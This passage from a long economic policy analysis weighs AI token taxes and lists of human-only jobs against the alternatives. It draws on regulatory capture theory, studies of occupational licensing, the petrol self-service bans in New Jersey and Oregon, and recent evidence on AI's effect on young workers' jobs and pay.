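A government could instead exempt whole sectors, such as schools and hospitals, which would protect most of the uses Gates mentions. But a hospital could then replace its billing department with AI tax-free, while a drug company using AI to search for new medicines would pay unless the law covered it too. Or the government could tax only employers whose workforce shrinks, much as Casar's bill does for companies that run open-weight models. It would then have to work out why each workforce shrank, and a growing company that automates heavily would have a tax advantage over a struggling one that doesn't. Sector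 exemptions are probably more practical, if Gates accepts some job losses in medicine and education.

### Would business move to Chinese models?

Bloomberg warns that a country that deliberately hinders AI while others move ahead is choosing decline relative to its "leading competitors". The editorial doesn't name China, but the concern could easily extend to Chinese AI companies. In 2017, Summers wrote that taxes on technology were likely to drive production offshore. A month later he told Marketplace that resisting technology would be "even less viable for a single country in international competition" (Brancaccio, 2017, *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense*).

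Whether an American customer would switch to a Chinese model to avoid the tax depends on what the law taxes. If it taxes the use of AI in the United States, tokens from Chinese and American companies carry the same tax, so switching doesn't avoid it. If it taxes only American developers, they are at a disadvantage. Gates says China is doing much of the advanced work on robots, but a tax on buying robots would likewise apply to both imported and American machines.

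The tax's weak point is enforcement. A Chinese seller with no American office could ignore the tax, and a business could run a Chinese open-weight model privately. As with other ways of avoiding the tax, few businesses would be tempted at a 3% rate, but many would be if the rate were high enough to replace payroll tax.

American businesses that use AI also compete with foreign ones that do. Suppose an American translation company spends a fifth of its budget on tokens and sells to customers around the world. A 3% tax on tokens adds 0.6% to its costs, which it can probably absorb. A 50% tax adds 10%, and a rival in a country without the tax could undercut it. The company would lose customers to that rival even if both used the same American model, so where the work happens matters more than where the model comes from.

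The tax might put American developers at some disadvantage to Chinese ones. A tax on sales in the United States would take a larger share of an American company's revenue than of a Chinese company's if the American company does more of its business there. At 3%, a company with $10 billion of taxable sales would have $300 million less for research and other spending. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that without international cooperation, multinational technology companies would avoid such taxes by using tax havens and transfers between their subsidiaries. Moving revenue on paper in this way would cost the government money without giving China any advantage.

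Gates wants the countries that host the leading AI developers to start agreeing on norms before competition makes agreement harder. A tax agreement would remove most of the problem, but he doesn't explain why a country that expected to gain from staying out would join.

A country acting alone could tax AI services where people consume them, as a value-added tax does, and leave exports untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood think existing sales tax systems could handle this. Such a tax would protect the translation company's foreign sales and remove the advantage of using AI in another country to serve American consumers. But like any token tax limited to final users, it would give employers no extra reason to keep their workers. To influence employers, Congress would have to tax AI as a business cost, and that kind of tax can push work abroad.

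## Would a list of human-only jobs serve the public or the best lobbyists?

Because Human Reserved would be a ban and not a tax, it could protect a job no matter how cheap the machine became. A place on the list would therefore be very valuable. The unnamed critics in Rzeczpospolita object that companies would lobby over any state register of protected occupations. Economists have made similar arguments about other regulations for more than fifty years.

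Suppose a rule preserves 1,000 jobs paying $50,000 a year and adds $30 million a year to the bills of a million customers, or $30 each. Few customers would write to a legislator over $30, and most would never find out why their bills had risen. A worker who stands to lose $50,000 might gladly give $500 to a campaign, and 1,000 such workers would have $500,000 to spend. Legislators would therefore hear almost entirely from the workers.

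### Who would get onto the list?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler built a general account of regulation on this imbalance. He argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a pattern economists call regulatory capture. Occupations seek such favours too, he argued, and one of these is a rule against substitutes. Butter producers want to suppress margarine, he wrote, and building unions had used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. Human Reserved would be such a rule, with AI as the substitute.

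Stigler also explained why a group might prefer such a rule to money. If the government subsidized everyone in an occupation, newcomers would join to collect the subsidy, and each member's share would shrink. Limiting who can compete keeps the gain with the existing members. Human Reserved would keep out machines but not people, so newcomers could still share in the benefit. Workers in a listed occupation would therefore have good reason to ask for limits on new human workers too.

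His theory also suggests that an occupation is more likely to win protection if it serves the general public than if it works for a few large employers. No single customer loses much, so the public has little reason to organise against it, while large employers can organise more easily. In the ten licensed professions Stigler compared, an average of about 40% of members worked for someone else in 1960, compared with almost 90% in seven unlicensed ones. Most people in customer support and software work for companies that would save money by automating their jobs, and those companies would lobby to keep those jobs off the list. Doctors and lawyers have strong professional associations and would be better placed, so the list could easily end up protecting the people who need it least.

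Stigler's own statistics were fairly weak, since the size of an occupation and its concentration in cities explained little about when each state began to license it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes the economist Sam Peltzman's later view that the theory fits trucking and licensing but does not easily explain the environmental rules that were spreading as Stigler wrote. A list of jobs closed to machines resembles licensing much more than a limit on pollution, so the lobbying objection is serious here.

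### What licensing laws have done

The best evidence on what happens when governments restrict who can do a job comes from occupational licensing. About one in five employed American adults under 65 holds a licence. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studies occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants and opticians. It estimates that licensing an entire occupation raises its wages by 15% and reduces employment by 29%. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, but this offset only 80% of the increase in prices. Licensing destroyed about 12% of the value that workers and customers would otherwise have got from the occupation.

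Workers bore about 70% of that loss, because their higher pay covered only 60% of what the required training cost them. Existing workers can still gain by lobbying for licensing, because new licensing laws often exempt them from the training. They get the higher pay, while people who join later have to pay for the courses.

Better service might justify higher prices, but the evidence that licensing improves service is mixed. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found that stricter licensing on an online home-improvement platform went with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. The John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in North Carolina, quotes a White House review in which only two of 12 studies found better quality. According to the same review, stricter rules for dental hygienists and assistants raise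 the average price of a dental visit by 7% to 11%.

Licensing has also saved lives. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that American laws requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8% between 1900 and 1940. Kleiner and Soltas expect licensing to do more good than harm in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, though they extrapolated this because they had no unlicensed states for comparison. The case against licensing is strongest for jobs where a bad worker does little damage.

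Licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by keeping some out, whereas Human Reserved should increase it by keeping machines out. Both would probably raise prices. If the government reserved a job for licensed people only, customers would pay more because both machines and unlicensed workers were excluded. Opening reserved jobs to any competent person would avoid the part of the increase caused by licensing.

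### Petrol in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, so every petrol station has to employ attendants. Customers using modern pumps, not robots, would replace the attendants, but the law still reserves paid work for people after technology has made that work unnecessary.

New Jersey's ban on self-service gas began as an attack on a competitor. In the late 1940s, Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack and undercut his rivals. According to the economics blog Econlife, the law stopped a station owner from charging 18.9 cents a gallon when the usual price was 21.9 cents. The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don’t pump their own gas* reports that competitors tried to intimidate Reingold and that someone shot at the station from a passing car. The competitors then formed an alliance and proposed the ban,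 according to the same article. The official justification was safety. The lobbyists were station owners, not attendants, which fits Rzeczpospolita's warning about corporations. A law firm that had been slow to adopt AI could likewise support reserving paralegal work for humans to stop a cheaper rival.

The later history fits the capture theory less well, because the ban has survived on public support without the industry's. New Jersey's station owners' association dropped its long-standing support for the ban after the pandemic made attendants hard to find. But nearly three in four residents opposed lifting it in a 2022 Rutgers poll, and Governor Phil Murphy had said in 2019 that trying to do so would be "political suicide".

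However, voters may underestimate what the ban costs them. Petrol is cheaper in New Jersey than in New York or Pennsylvania, so drivers have little reason to suspect that they are overpaying. *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (Melo, 2023) estimates the effect of a similar ban in Oregon, which allowed self-service in its less populated counties from 2018. Prices in those counties fell by 4.4 cents a gallon compared with the rest of the state. In a 2022 opinion piece for The Philadelphia Inquirer, Melo and a co-author estimated that New Jersey drivers could save more, up to 8 cents a gallon, because labour costs more there.

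These figures allow a rough estimate of what each job costs. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) puts the number of attendants at about 7,000 and their pay at $16 an hour, or about $33,000 for a full-time year. If New Jersey has six million drivers and each buys 656 gallons a year (the national average Melo uses), 4.4 cents a gallon comes to $173 million a year, or about $24,700 per attendant. At 8 cents a gallon, the cost per attendant is about $45,000, more than the attendant earns.

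The true cost per job saved may be higher, because without the ban stations would keep some of these workers as cashiers. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis calculated in *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012) that Oregon had 9,810 petrol station employees and would have had 7,403 if it employed them at the same rate as neighbouring Washington State. By that comparison, Oregon's ban accounted for only about a quarter of the jobs.

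Bans also affect which businesses open. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) found that the bans slowed the spread of convenience stores in both states. Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blamed New Jersey's law for keeping out Buc-ee's, a Texas chain of large travel stops.

Oregon banned self-serve fueling in 1951 to improve safety and protect jobs, according to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*, and ended the ban in August 2023. Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024) reports that the state was short of 596 attendants in 2022, up from 200 in 2017, and that employers described 93% of the vacancies as hard to fill. Selsky's *‘It’s about time’* (2023) reports that a union still opposed the repeal, calling it a "blatant cash grab for large corporations". The state Senate passed the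 repeal by 16 votes to 9.

Under the new law, a station can't have more self-service pumps than attended ones, and it has to charge the same price at both. Drivers can still have an attendant without paying extra, but those who serve themselves save no money. This may be why the Knee Regulatory Research Center saw no clear change in Oregon's prices, although other changes in petrol prices could have hidden an effect.

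### What does each protected job cost?

The $30 million in the opening example is the yearly difference in cost between human workers and machines. A thousand workers at $50,000 each cost $50 million a year. If machines could do the work equally well for $20,000 per job, they would cost $20 million. If competition would have passed those savings on to buyers, keeping the workers costs buyers $30 million a year, or $30,000 per job.

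The government could instead let employers automate, collect the same $30 million from buyers and give each former worker $30,000 a year. Anyone who found a job paying more than $20,000 would be better off than before, and buyers would pay no more than under the reservation. But if there were no other jobs, each worker would have $30,000 instead of $50,000. Restoring their old incomes would take $50 million, on top of the $20 million for the machines. So the argument for paying people directly is strong if they can find other work, but weaker in the future Gates expects.

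A wage subsidy of $30,000 per job would keep the workers employed at the same cost as the ban. Legislators would have to fund it from the budget, where voters and journalists could see it, whereas a ban hides the cost in prices. If the machine's cost fell to $5,000, each protected job would cost $45,000 a year. Legislators would notice the extra $15 million in subsidies, but customers under a ban might never know how much they could have saved.

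Tariffs have been a far more expensive way to save jobs. The 2018 American tariffs on washing machines created about 1,800 jobs and cost consumers about $815,000 per job, according to the Daily Herald, which puts the usual cost of government job creation at about $30,000 per job. FEE, a free-market group, cites $926,500 per job for tariffs on Chinese tyres. The cost is high partly because customers pay more even for goods that domestic workers would have made anyway. The price of dryers also rose, although the washing machine tariffs didn't cover them, according to the American Economic Association.

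The economist Dean Baker objects that some of this money goes to higher pay for workers who would have had jobs anyway, which is a benefit if the aim is to help workers. He also points out that the calculation leaves out effects on the rest of the economy.

In the simple example, a reserved job costs about a twenty-seventh as much as a washing-machine job, because buyers pay extra only for work that machines would have taken over. The cost could be higher if the rule also raised wages. Suppose it covers 10,000 workers at $50,000 each, but machines would have replaced only 1,000 of them. If all 10,000 used the protection to win a 15% pay rise, the increase Kleiner and Soltas found for licensing, buyers would pay another $75 million, and the cost per job saved would rise from $30,000 to $105,000. Baker's point applies here too, since the $75 million would go to the workers, but most of them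 were never at risk of losing their jobs.

### When people want a person

These calculations count the cost of the worker but assume that having a person do the job adds no benefit. That is reasonable for filling a tank but not for a jury, which many people value because its members are fellow citizens. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* contrasts valuing human involvement for itself with the usual reason for keeping people involved, which is that AI makes mistakes. The usual reason weakens as AI improves, but Gates's reason for having a person tell a patient about an incurable disease would still apply even if a robot could do it perfectly.

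A free-market critic can reply that people who value human service will pay for it, so no ban is necessary. This is a good answer for restaurants and haircuts, where customers can go elsewhere. It works less well for a patient with advanced dementia, who can't shop around, or for a trial, where the public has an interest in how the court reaches its verdict. Kleiner and Soltas allow for similar exceptions to their case against licensing, such as building work that could injure a passer-by.

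Where people can choose for themselves, Oregon's compromise might be better than a ban. The law could require hospitals to offer every patient a conversation with a doctor at no extra charge, while letting those who prefer a machine use one. It would be hard to keep the human option available as fewer people used it. During the debate on self-service petrol, State Senator Lew Frederick worried that Oregon was moving towards getting rid of attendants altogether.

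If protection is meant to be temporary, as for people like Gates's 55-year-old construction worker, the main lobbying risk is that it won't end on time. Oregon kept its ban on self-service gas for 72 years, long after pumps had become safer. A government could reduce this risk by protecting specific workers instead of an occupation. If the law covered workers who were at least 55 when it began, and they retired at 67, the protection would expire after 12 years. The law would have to take effect as soon as the government announced it, or employers could dismiss the workers beforehand.

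### Would reserved care go to the rich?

Etzioni opposes reserving care work for humans mainly because there aren't enough carers. In his GeekWire column, he cites median pay of $34,900 a year for home health and personal care aides and a forecast of roughly 765,000 openings every year through 2034. About a third of home care aides are immigrants, so tighter immigration enforcement could reduce the supply further. In such a market, he writes, a rule reserving care for people "reserves care for the families who can outbid everyone else."

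Suppose a town has 100 families who each need 20 hours of care a week, but its aides can provide only 1,500 of the 2,000 hours. If the law allows only human care, 500 hours go unfilled, and the poorest families are the most likely to go without. If machines can cover the missing hours, nobody has to lose time with an aide. Etzioni has an interest in this conclusion because he sits on the board of ElliQ, but aides' pay and the number of job openings are public record, and his interest doesn't make the argument weaker.

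This is an argument against banning machines where there is no carer to replace, and Gates may not want such a ban. He would let professionals use AI, and he accepts that Japan, which is short of young carers, might welcome robots. A rule could forbid an agency from replacing its aides with machines but allow machines for hours that nobody is available to cover. The agency would then have a reason to offer pay so low that nobody applied, so the government would have to require a reasonable offer before accepting that there was a shortage.

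The shortage of carers might shrink if AI put many people out of work and some of them moved into caregiving. Etzioni has long argued that displaced workers should do so, but he thinks raising pay enough to attract them would take a lot of money. Without that money, the jobs could stay empty even while unemployment rose.

His argument doesn't apply to juries, because courts summon jurors and defendants don't bid for them. It is also weaker for temporary protection in factories and construction, where workers outnumber the remaining jobs, so rich customers wouldn't be taking scarce workers from poor ones. Buyers would still pay more, which is why Etzioni opposes freezing the number of jobs.

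### Who decides, and who checks?

If Congress wrote the list, every occupation would have a reason to lobby Congress. If each occupation's professional board decided, insiders would be deciding whether to protect their own occupation. An independent commission might do better, particularly if it had to publish the cost of each protected job and every entry expired after five years unless the commission renewed it. Stigler would have doubted even this, because he thought a commission would change only if its political support changed and its members were rewarded for something other than serving the industry. Workers would also organise to support every renewal, while customers probably still wouldn't organise to oppose it.

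Cheating at a petrol station is easy to see, because either an attendant fills the car or the driver does. The Oregon fire marshal's office monitors stations and takes complaints about them, according to the fuel industry group WPMA. It is much harder to tell who made a decision in an office. If a benefits officer signs 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, each one averages 72 seconds, so AI may have done nearly all the work even though a person is formally in charge.

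Letting professionals use AI makes this problem worse. A school could use AI tutors to double its class sizes, employ half as many teachers, and still comply with the rule because every class would have a teacher in charge. To preserve the jobs, the government would also need to set a maximum class size and write a separate staffing rule for every other reserved occupation, and each of these rules would attract lobbying.

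Penalties would have to be large. New Jersey's fine is $50 to $250 for a first offence and $500 for each later one, which wouldn't deter an employer who saves $30,000 a year by secretly automating a job. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $300,000 per job to make cheating unprofitable. Enforcement would be especially difficult in private homes. Stigler gave domestic servants as an example of an occupation that the government would struggle to control entry into. Home care has the same problem, since few governments would want to search a family's house for an illegal robot.

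### When other countries automate

Foreign competition, the problem Axios raised, hardly matters for childcare, juries and petrol stations, because the work has to be done locally. But a law firm's clients could send their documents to a foreign firm that uses AI. Stigler noticed a similar limit within the United States, where occupations with a national market, such as engineering, had little or no licensing because employers could recruit in another state if one state pushed up pay.

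Suppose a factory has costs of $100 million a year, half of which go to 1,000 workers in jobs reserved for humans. A foreign rival that replaces those workers with machines at $20,000 per job has costs of $70 million and can charge 30% less. The factory would probably lose its customers, and its workers would lose their jobs without being replaced by machines at home. A tariff of about 43% would make the prices equal in the United States, but it wouldn't help the factory sell abroad, and other countries might retaliate. Factory workers late in their careers, whom Gates suggests protecting temporarily, are therefore among the hardest to protect by reserving jobs. Construction workers would be easier to protect because most building has to happen on site, although a builder could still import factory-made walls and bathrooms.

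## Will displaced workers find other work without protection?

Reserving jobs for people makes most sense if the workers who would otherwise lose them can't find decent work elsewhere. Free-market critics generally expect these workers to find it. So far, the data mostly support the critics about experienced workers. Young people trying to start office careers have had a harder time, and economists can't yet tell how much of their difficulty is due to AI.

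### Why Boudreaux trusts people to adapt

Boudreaux trusts trial and error because free people have "local knowledge" that governments lack. He writes that almost all the institutions of a market economy developed this way, and he cites the economist Oliver Williamson on what those institutions are. His reasoning closely follows Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, though he doesn't mention Hayek.

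Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it never reaches officials as statistics. In his example, if a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without needing to know why, and without anyone having to work out centrally who can best spare some.

Suppose AI takes over most of the bookkeeping in a town. One former bookkeeper knows that the local builders are always late with their permits, and starts a business handling the paperwork. Another has heard that a clinic keeps losing receptionists. A labour ministry couldn't have planned for either opening because it wouldn't know about them.

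Hayek's argument is stronger against Human Reserved than against a token tax. A ban stops employers and customers from trying the machine at all, whereas a tax changes one price and lets people respond as they like. The argument also doesn't establish what wage the market will offer. When motor vehicles replaced working horses, the economy adapted well, but the horses didn't benefit. An economy could adapt to AI just as smoothly and still leave some workers with much lower pay.

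### Is there a fixed amount of work?

Economists use the term "lump of labour" fallacy for the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, cites film special effects, which employ more people now than before computers could generate images. When a tool makes something cheaper, people usually want more of it, and they also think of new things to do. AEI and Bloomberg's editors also point out that jobs are bundles of tasks. An AI that drafts a good legal brief doesn't replace a lawyer whose clients also want judgement and somebody to hold responsible.

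The critics' favourite historical example is farming, which fell from about a third of American employment in the early 20th century to about 2% by 2017. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, argues in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that if automation caused permanent unemployment, the tractor should have done so. The farming figures don't depend on the firm's account. The failure of John Maynard Keynes's best-known forecast also supports the critics. He predicted in 1930 that growth would bring a 15-hour working week within a hundred years, as The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI* recounts. With four years to go, most full-time employees still work more than twice that, partly because people kept finding new things to buy.

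History shows that automation doesn't have to cause lasting unemployment. But it can't show that the next machine will leave people enough work, because every earlier machine was unable to do most kinds of work, and displaced workers could move into those. Gates replies that farm workers' descendants moved into jobs that required human thought, and that AI can now do that thinking.

In the abridged essay, Gates expects cheaper software to create new demand for it, so he doesn't assume a fixed amount of work. He expects this demand to mean that fewer software engineers lose their jobs on balance, as long as people remain better at some tasks, such as design. He and the critics can therefore agree that demand will grow, but they disagree about whether people or machines will do the extra work.

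If a robot could do every job as well as a person for $10 an hour, no employer would pay a person more than that, even if there were unlimited work. Prices would fall too, so $10 would buy more than it does now, but Gates's $20-an-hour worker could still end up poorer. A critic can reply that robots and computing power will be scarce for a long time, so their owners will use them where they are most profitable and leave the rest of the work to people. That argument is plausible while chips are expensive, but becomes less so as they get cheaper.

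The speed of job losses also matters. Farming's share of employment fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could automate a quarter of American working hours but displace only 6% to 7% of jobs by the time companies have fully adopted it, according to *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse*. If adoption took ten years, that would be about 0.65 points a year, roughly twice the rate in farming. About 10 million people would be displaced, or a million a year, compared with the roughly 20 million whom American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary year. The American labour market could probably absorb that, though the losses would be concentrated in a few occupations.

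Gates expects a bigger and faster change. In extracts from his essay in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he argues that once one company automates and cuts its prices, its rivals have to follow or lose out to start-ups. He thinks the biggest change will come when AI makes almost no errors, because employers will then have no reason to pay someone to check it. This directly answers AEI's point about bundles of tasks, because the need for checking is much of the reason those bundles still include a person. The need for someone to take the blame might preserve far fewer jobs.

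### What has happened to young workers?

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study of payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. The August 2026 update follows the same set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly help with or take over.

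They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

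Young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. The 19% is the gap between these results (89 is 19% less than 110), so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. About half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison jobs. If a graduate trains as an electrician instead of becoming a junior programmer, employment falls in the exposed jobs and rises in the others, so the gap widens even though the graduate has found work.

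Young workers' total employment at these firms fell by about 2%, while employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11%. Together, the figures imply that young workers' gains in less exposed jobs offset roughly two-thirds of their losses in exposed ones. Boudreaux could fairly call that adaptation, but it is incomplete, and the payroll records don't show whether the people who missed out on office jobs were the ones who got the less exposed jobs.

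Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, but several findings suggest that it did. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But the gap shrinks when the comparison allows for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the country. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, they add that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to their choice of method after they improved the data.

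They found that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Hayek's local knowledge is mostly tacit, so AI may be weakest at the work Boudreaux thinks people do best. But people acquire this knowledge in junior jobs, which employers are filling less often.

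Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, scored each college major by the AI exposure of the occupations its recent graduates had entered before generative AI spread. Fixing the score in advance keeps later career changes from distorting it. The version that the US Census Bureau published in September 2026 found that employment among the most exposed new graduates was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13% lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors, so many did find other work, but it paid less.

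That is a little worse than graduating into a large recession, which typically costs about 10% of first-year earnings. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, makes the same comparison for computer science and related subjects. Most of the loss from a recession fades within about seven years. If Gates is right that AI's effects won't pass with the business cycle, this loss might not fade, but it is too early to tell. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the new research strengthens the case that AI is responsible, but technology companies had also hired too many people and were cutting back.

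The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI doesn't appear to be causing the weak job market for young graduates. The share of these graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen slightly in three years but is still lower than in 2017. The institute generally favours stronger protection for workers, so it has no obvious reason to play down AI's effect on them.

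Torsten Slok, an economist at the asset manager Apollo, blames newcomers' difficulties on a market in which employers do little hiring or firing, according to Fortune (2026). Low hiring across the economy would hurt newcomers even without AI, but it wouldn't easily explain why they did worse in occupations exposed to AI than in others, unless hiring was also lower in those occupations.

Slok's own research suggests that AI may be hurting workers by slowing wage growth. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where workers used AI heavily. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that employment changed while base pay held steady. The two results may be partly compatible, because Edlich and Slok's employment figures cover whole occupations, where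 gains among older workers can hide losses among younger ones. But their largest effect, a 24.3% decline, is among service workers, who don't seem the most likely to lose pay because of chatbots, so something other than AI may have held down those wages.

### Gupta's job postings and the missing office jobs

Gupta reads the evidence much more optimistically. In the Robert H. Smith School of Business article of August 31, he notes that American employers posted 4.2 million new jobs in the last quarter of 2025, up from 4.0 million in the same quarter of 2019. Postings aimed at recent graduates made up 12.6% of the total, up from 8.7% in early 2018 and 11.7% when ChatGPT came out. Unemployment was 4.1% in July 2026, down from 4.4% in March. He expects young people to do well because they are cheaper to hire and more used to AI.

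Like the Stanford data, these figures rule out a general collapse in hiring plans, but they are weaker evidence about young office workers. Not every posting leads to a hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less committed to filling. Gupta's share also covers the whole economy, so a rise in openings for junior nurses could offset a fall in openings for junior analysts.

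Low unemployment is also less reassuring than it looks. US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that the economy created almost no jobs in 2025. Unemployment stayed low because the labour force hardly grew either.

In November, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds training, published newer figures in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. Like the Stanford researchers, Irwin and Brown attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. Their figures may also explain why Gupta sees no problem. Across the economy, the share of postings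 for entry-level jobs barely changed in the year to June 2026, but in industries that use AI widely it was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

The 1.5 million shortfall combines a fall of about 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023 with the growth that would have occurred had the old trend continued, so it isn't a count of people out of work. If the old trend was unsustainable, the true gap is smaller. Other employers added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, about six for every white-collar job lost, but that doesn't show whether a would-be paralegal got one of them or what it paid.

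The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI, so its headline number is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it might seem. In February, Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dated the start of the losses in the main white-collar sectors to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and few companies could have reorganised around it. AI probably didn't start the losses, though it may explain why they continued.

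Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US began with more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. RAISE US therefore has some reason to stress the need for training, and its AI partners would probably prefer retraining to a tax.

### Are people already changing course?

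If Boudreaux is right, students should be moving away from threatened careers without anyone telling them to, and Goldman Sachs found that they are. Its researchers worked out where graduates of more than 180 majors worked and how easily AI could automate those jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that students may be switching majors faster than in the past, when this took a few years.

Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found instead that students weren't avoiding degrees exposed to AI and young graduates weren't leaving their fields. It suggests that signals from the job market may still be too unclear to act on, or that courses may be changing from within, so students don't need to switch. The second explanation would support Boudreaux's argument, but the first would be a problem for it, because decentralised adjustment depends on people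 being able to interpret wages and vacancies, and students have to choose a major years before they find out what it is worth.

### Help for workers instead of protected jobs

Most of the critics want displaced workers to get help. In a GeekWire column, Etzioni favours pay top-ups, while Bloomberg's editors favour a larger earned income tax credit, and both want more retraining. The editors would also cut back licensing rules so people can change occupations more easily, for example by letting nurse practitioners do work that used to need a doctor.

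Wage insurance tops up a worker's pay based on their old wage. If someone loses a $50,000 job and becomes a care aide on $34,900, the median Etzioni cites, insurance covering half the difference would pay $7,550 a year. The United States offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers estimated that the scheme paid for itself. But a Canadian trial in the 1990s produced only a small increase in full-time work.

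The American result is promising for Gates's 55-year-old construction worker, provided there are other jobs to take. But on current evidence, AI is most likely to have hurt graduates who never got a first job, and wage insurance does nothing for them because they have no old wage to insure.

The earned income tax credit doesn't depend on a previous job, but it currently helps mostly parents. In 2025 a worker without children could get at most $649, and nothing with earnings above about $19,100. The care aide in the example would therefore receive no credit unless she had children at home. To help most displaced workers, Congress would have to redesign the credit, not just enlarge it.

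Retraining has a mixed record. In a separate study of the trade programme, Hyman found that workers who got access to its training and benefits earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't, but the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Programmes that prepare people for particular industries, with employers involved, have done better. Lawrence Katz and three colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. These programmes screen applicants carefully, so a government that offered the same courses to everyone should expect smaller gains.

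Hayek's argument also applies to retraining. Officials who can't foresee which jobs will appear can't know what to train people for, which may be why programmes built around employers' actual vacancies work better. Gates's concern is different because, according to Axios, he expects AI to outperform people so widely that retraining won't be enough.

Gupta says his four-day week could absorb the loss of 20% of human work. A hundred people working five days supply 500 days of work. If AI takes over 100 of those days, the same hundred people can do the remaining 400 in four days each. This works if AI takes over a fifth of everybody's tasks, but not if it takes over all the tasks of one person in five, because a call-centre worker who loses their job can't easily fill in for a surgeon one day a week.

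Employers or workers also have to bear the cost of a four-day week. If weekly pay stays the same, each hour of work costs the employer 25% more, which makes replacing workers with machines even more attractive. If pay falls by a fifth, the workers bear the cost. Gupta mentions promising early results from four-day schedules, but such trials mostly test whether existing staff can do their work in less time, which doesn't show that employers would hire more people.

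Sharing out hours is necessary only if there isn't enough work to go round, so this proposal is in tension with rejecting the lump of labour, the idea that the amount of work is fixed. Gates suggested a milder version, with shorter days and earlier retirement as part of his route to reserving 40% of jobs, but unlike most of the critics, he expects a shortage of work.

| Measure | Older worker who takes a lower-paid job | Graduate who can't get a first job | If wages fall across the economy |
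|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Replaces part of the lost pay | Pays nothing | Claims rise |
| Larger tax credit | Helps if earnings are low enough | Helps only after finding work | More people qualify |
| Retraining | Helps if employers have vacancies | Same | Fewer jobs to train for |
| Four-day week | May prevent the job loss | Helps if employers fill the freed hours | Payroll tax falls if pay does |

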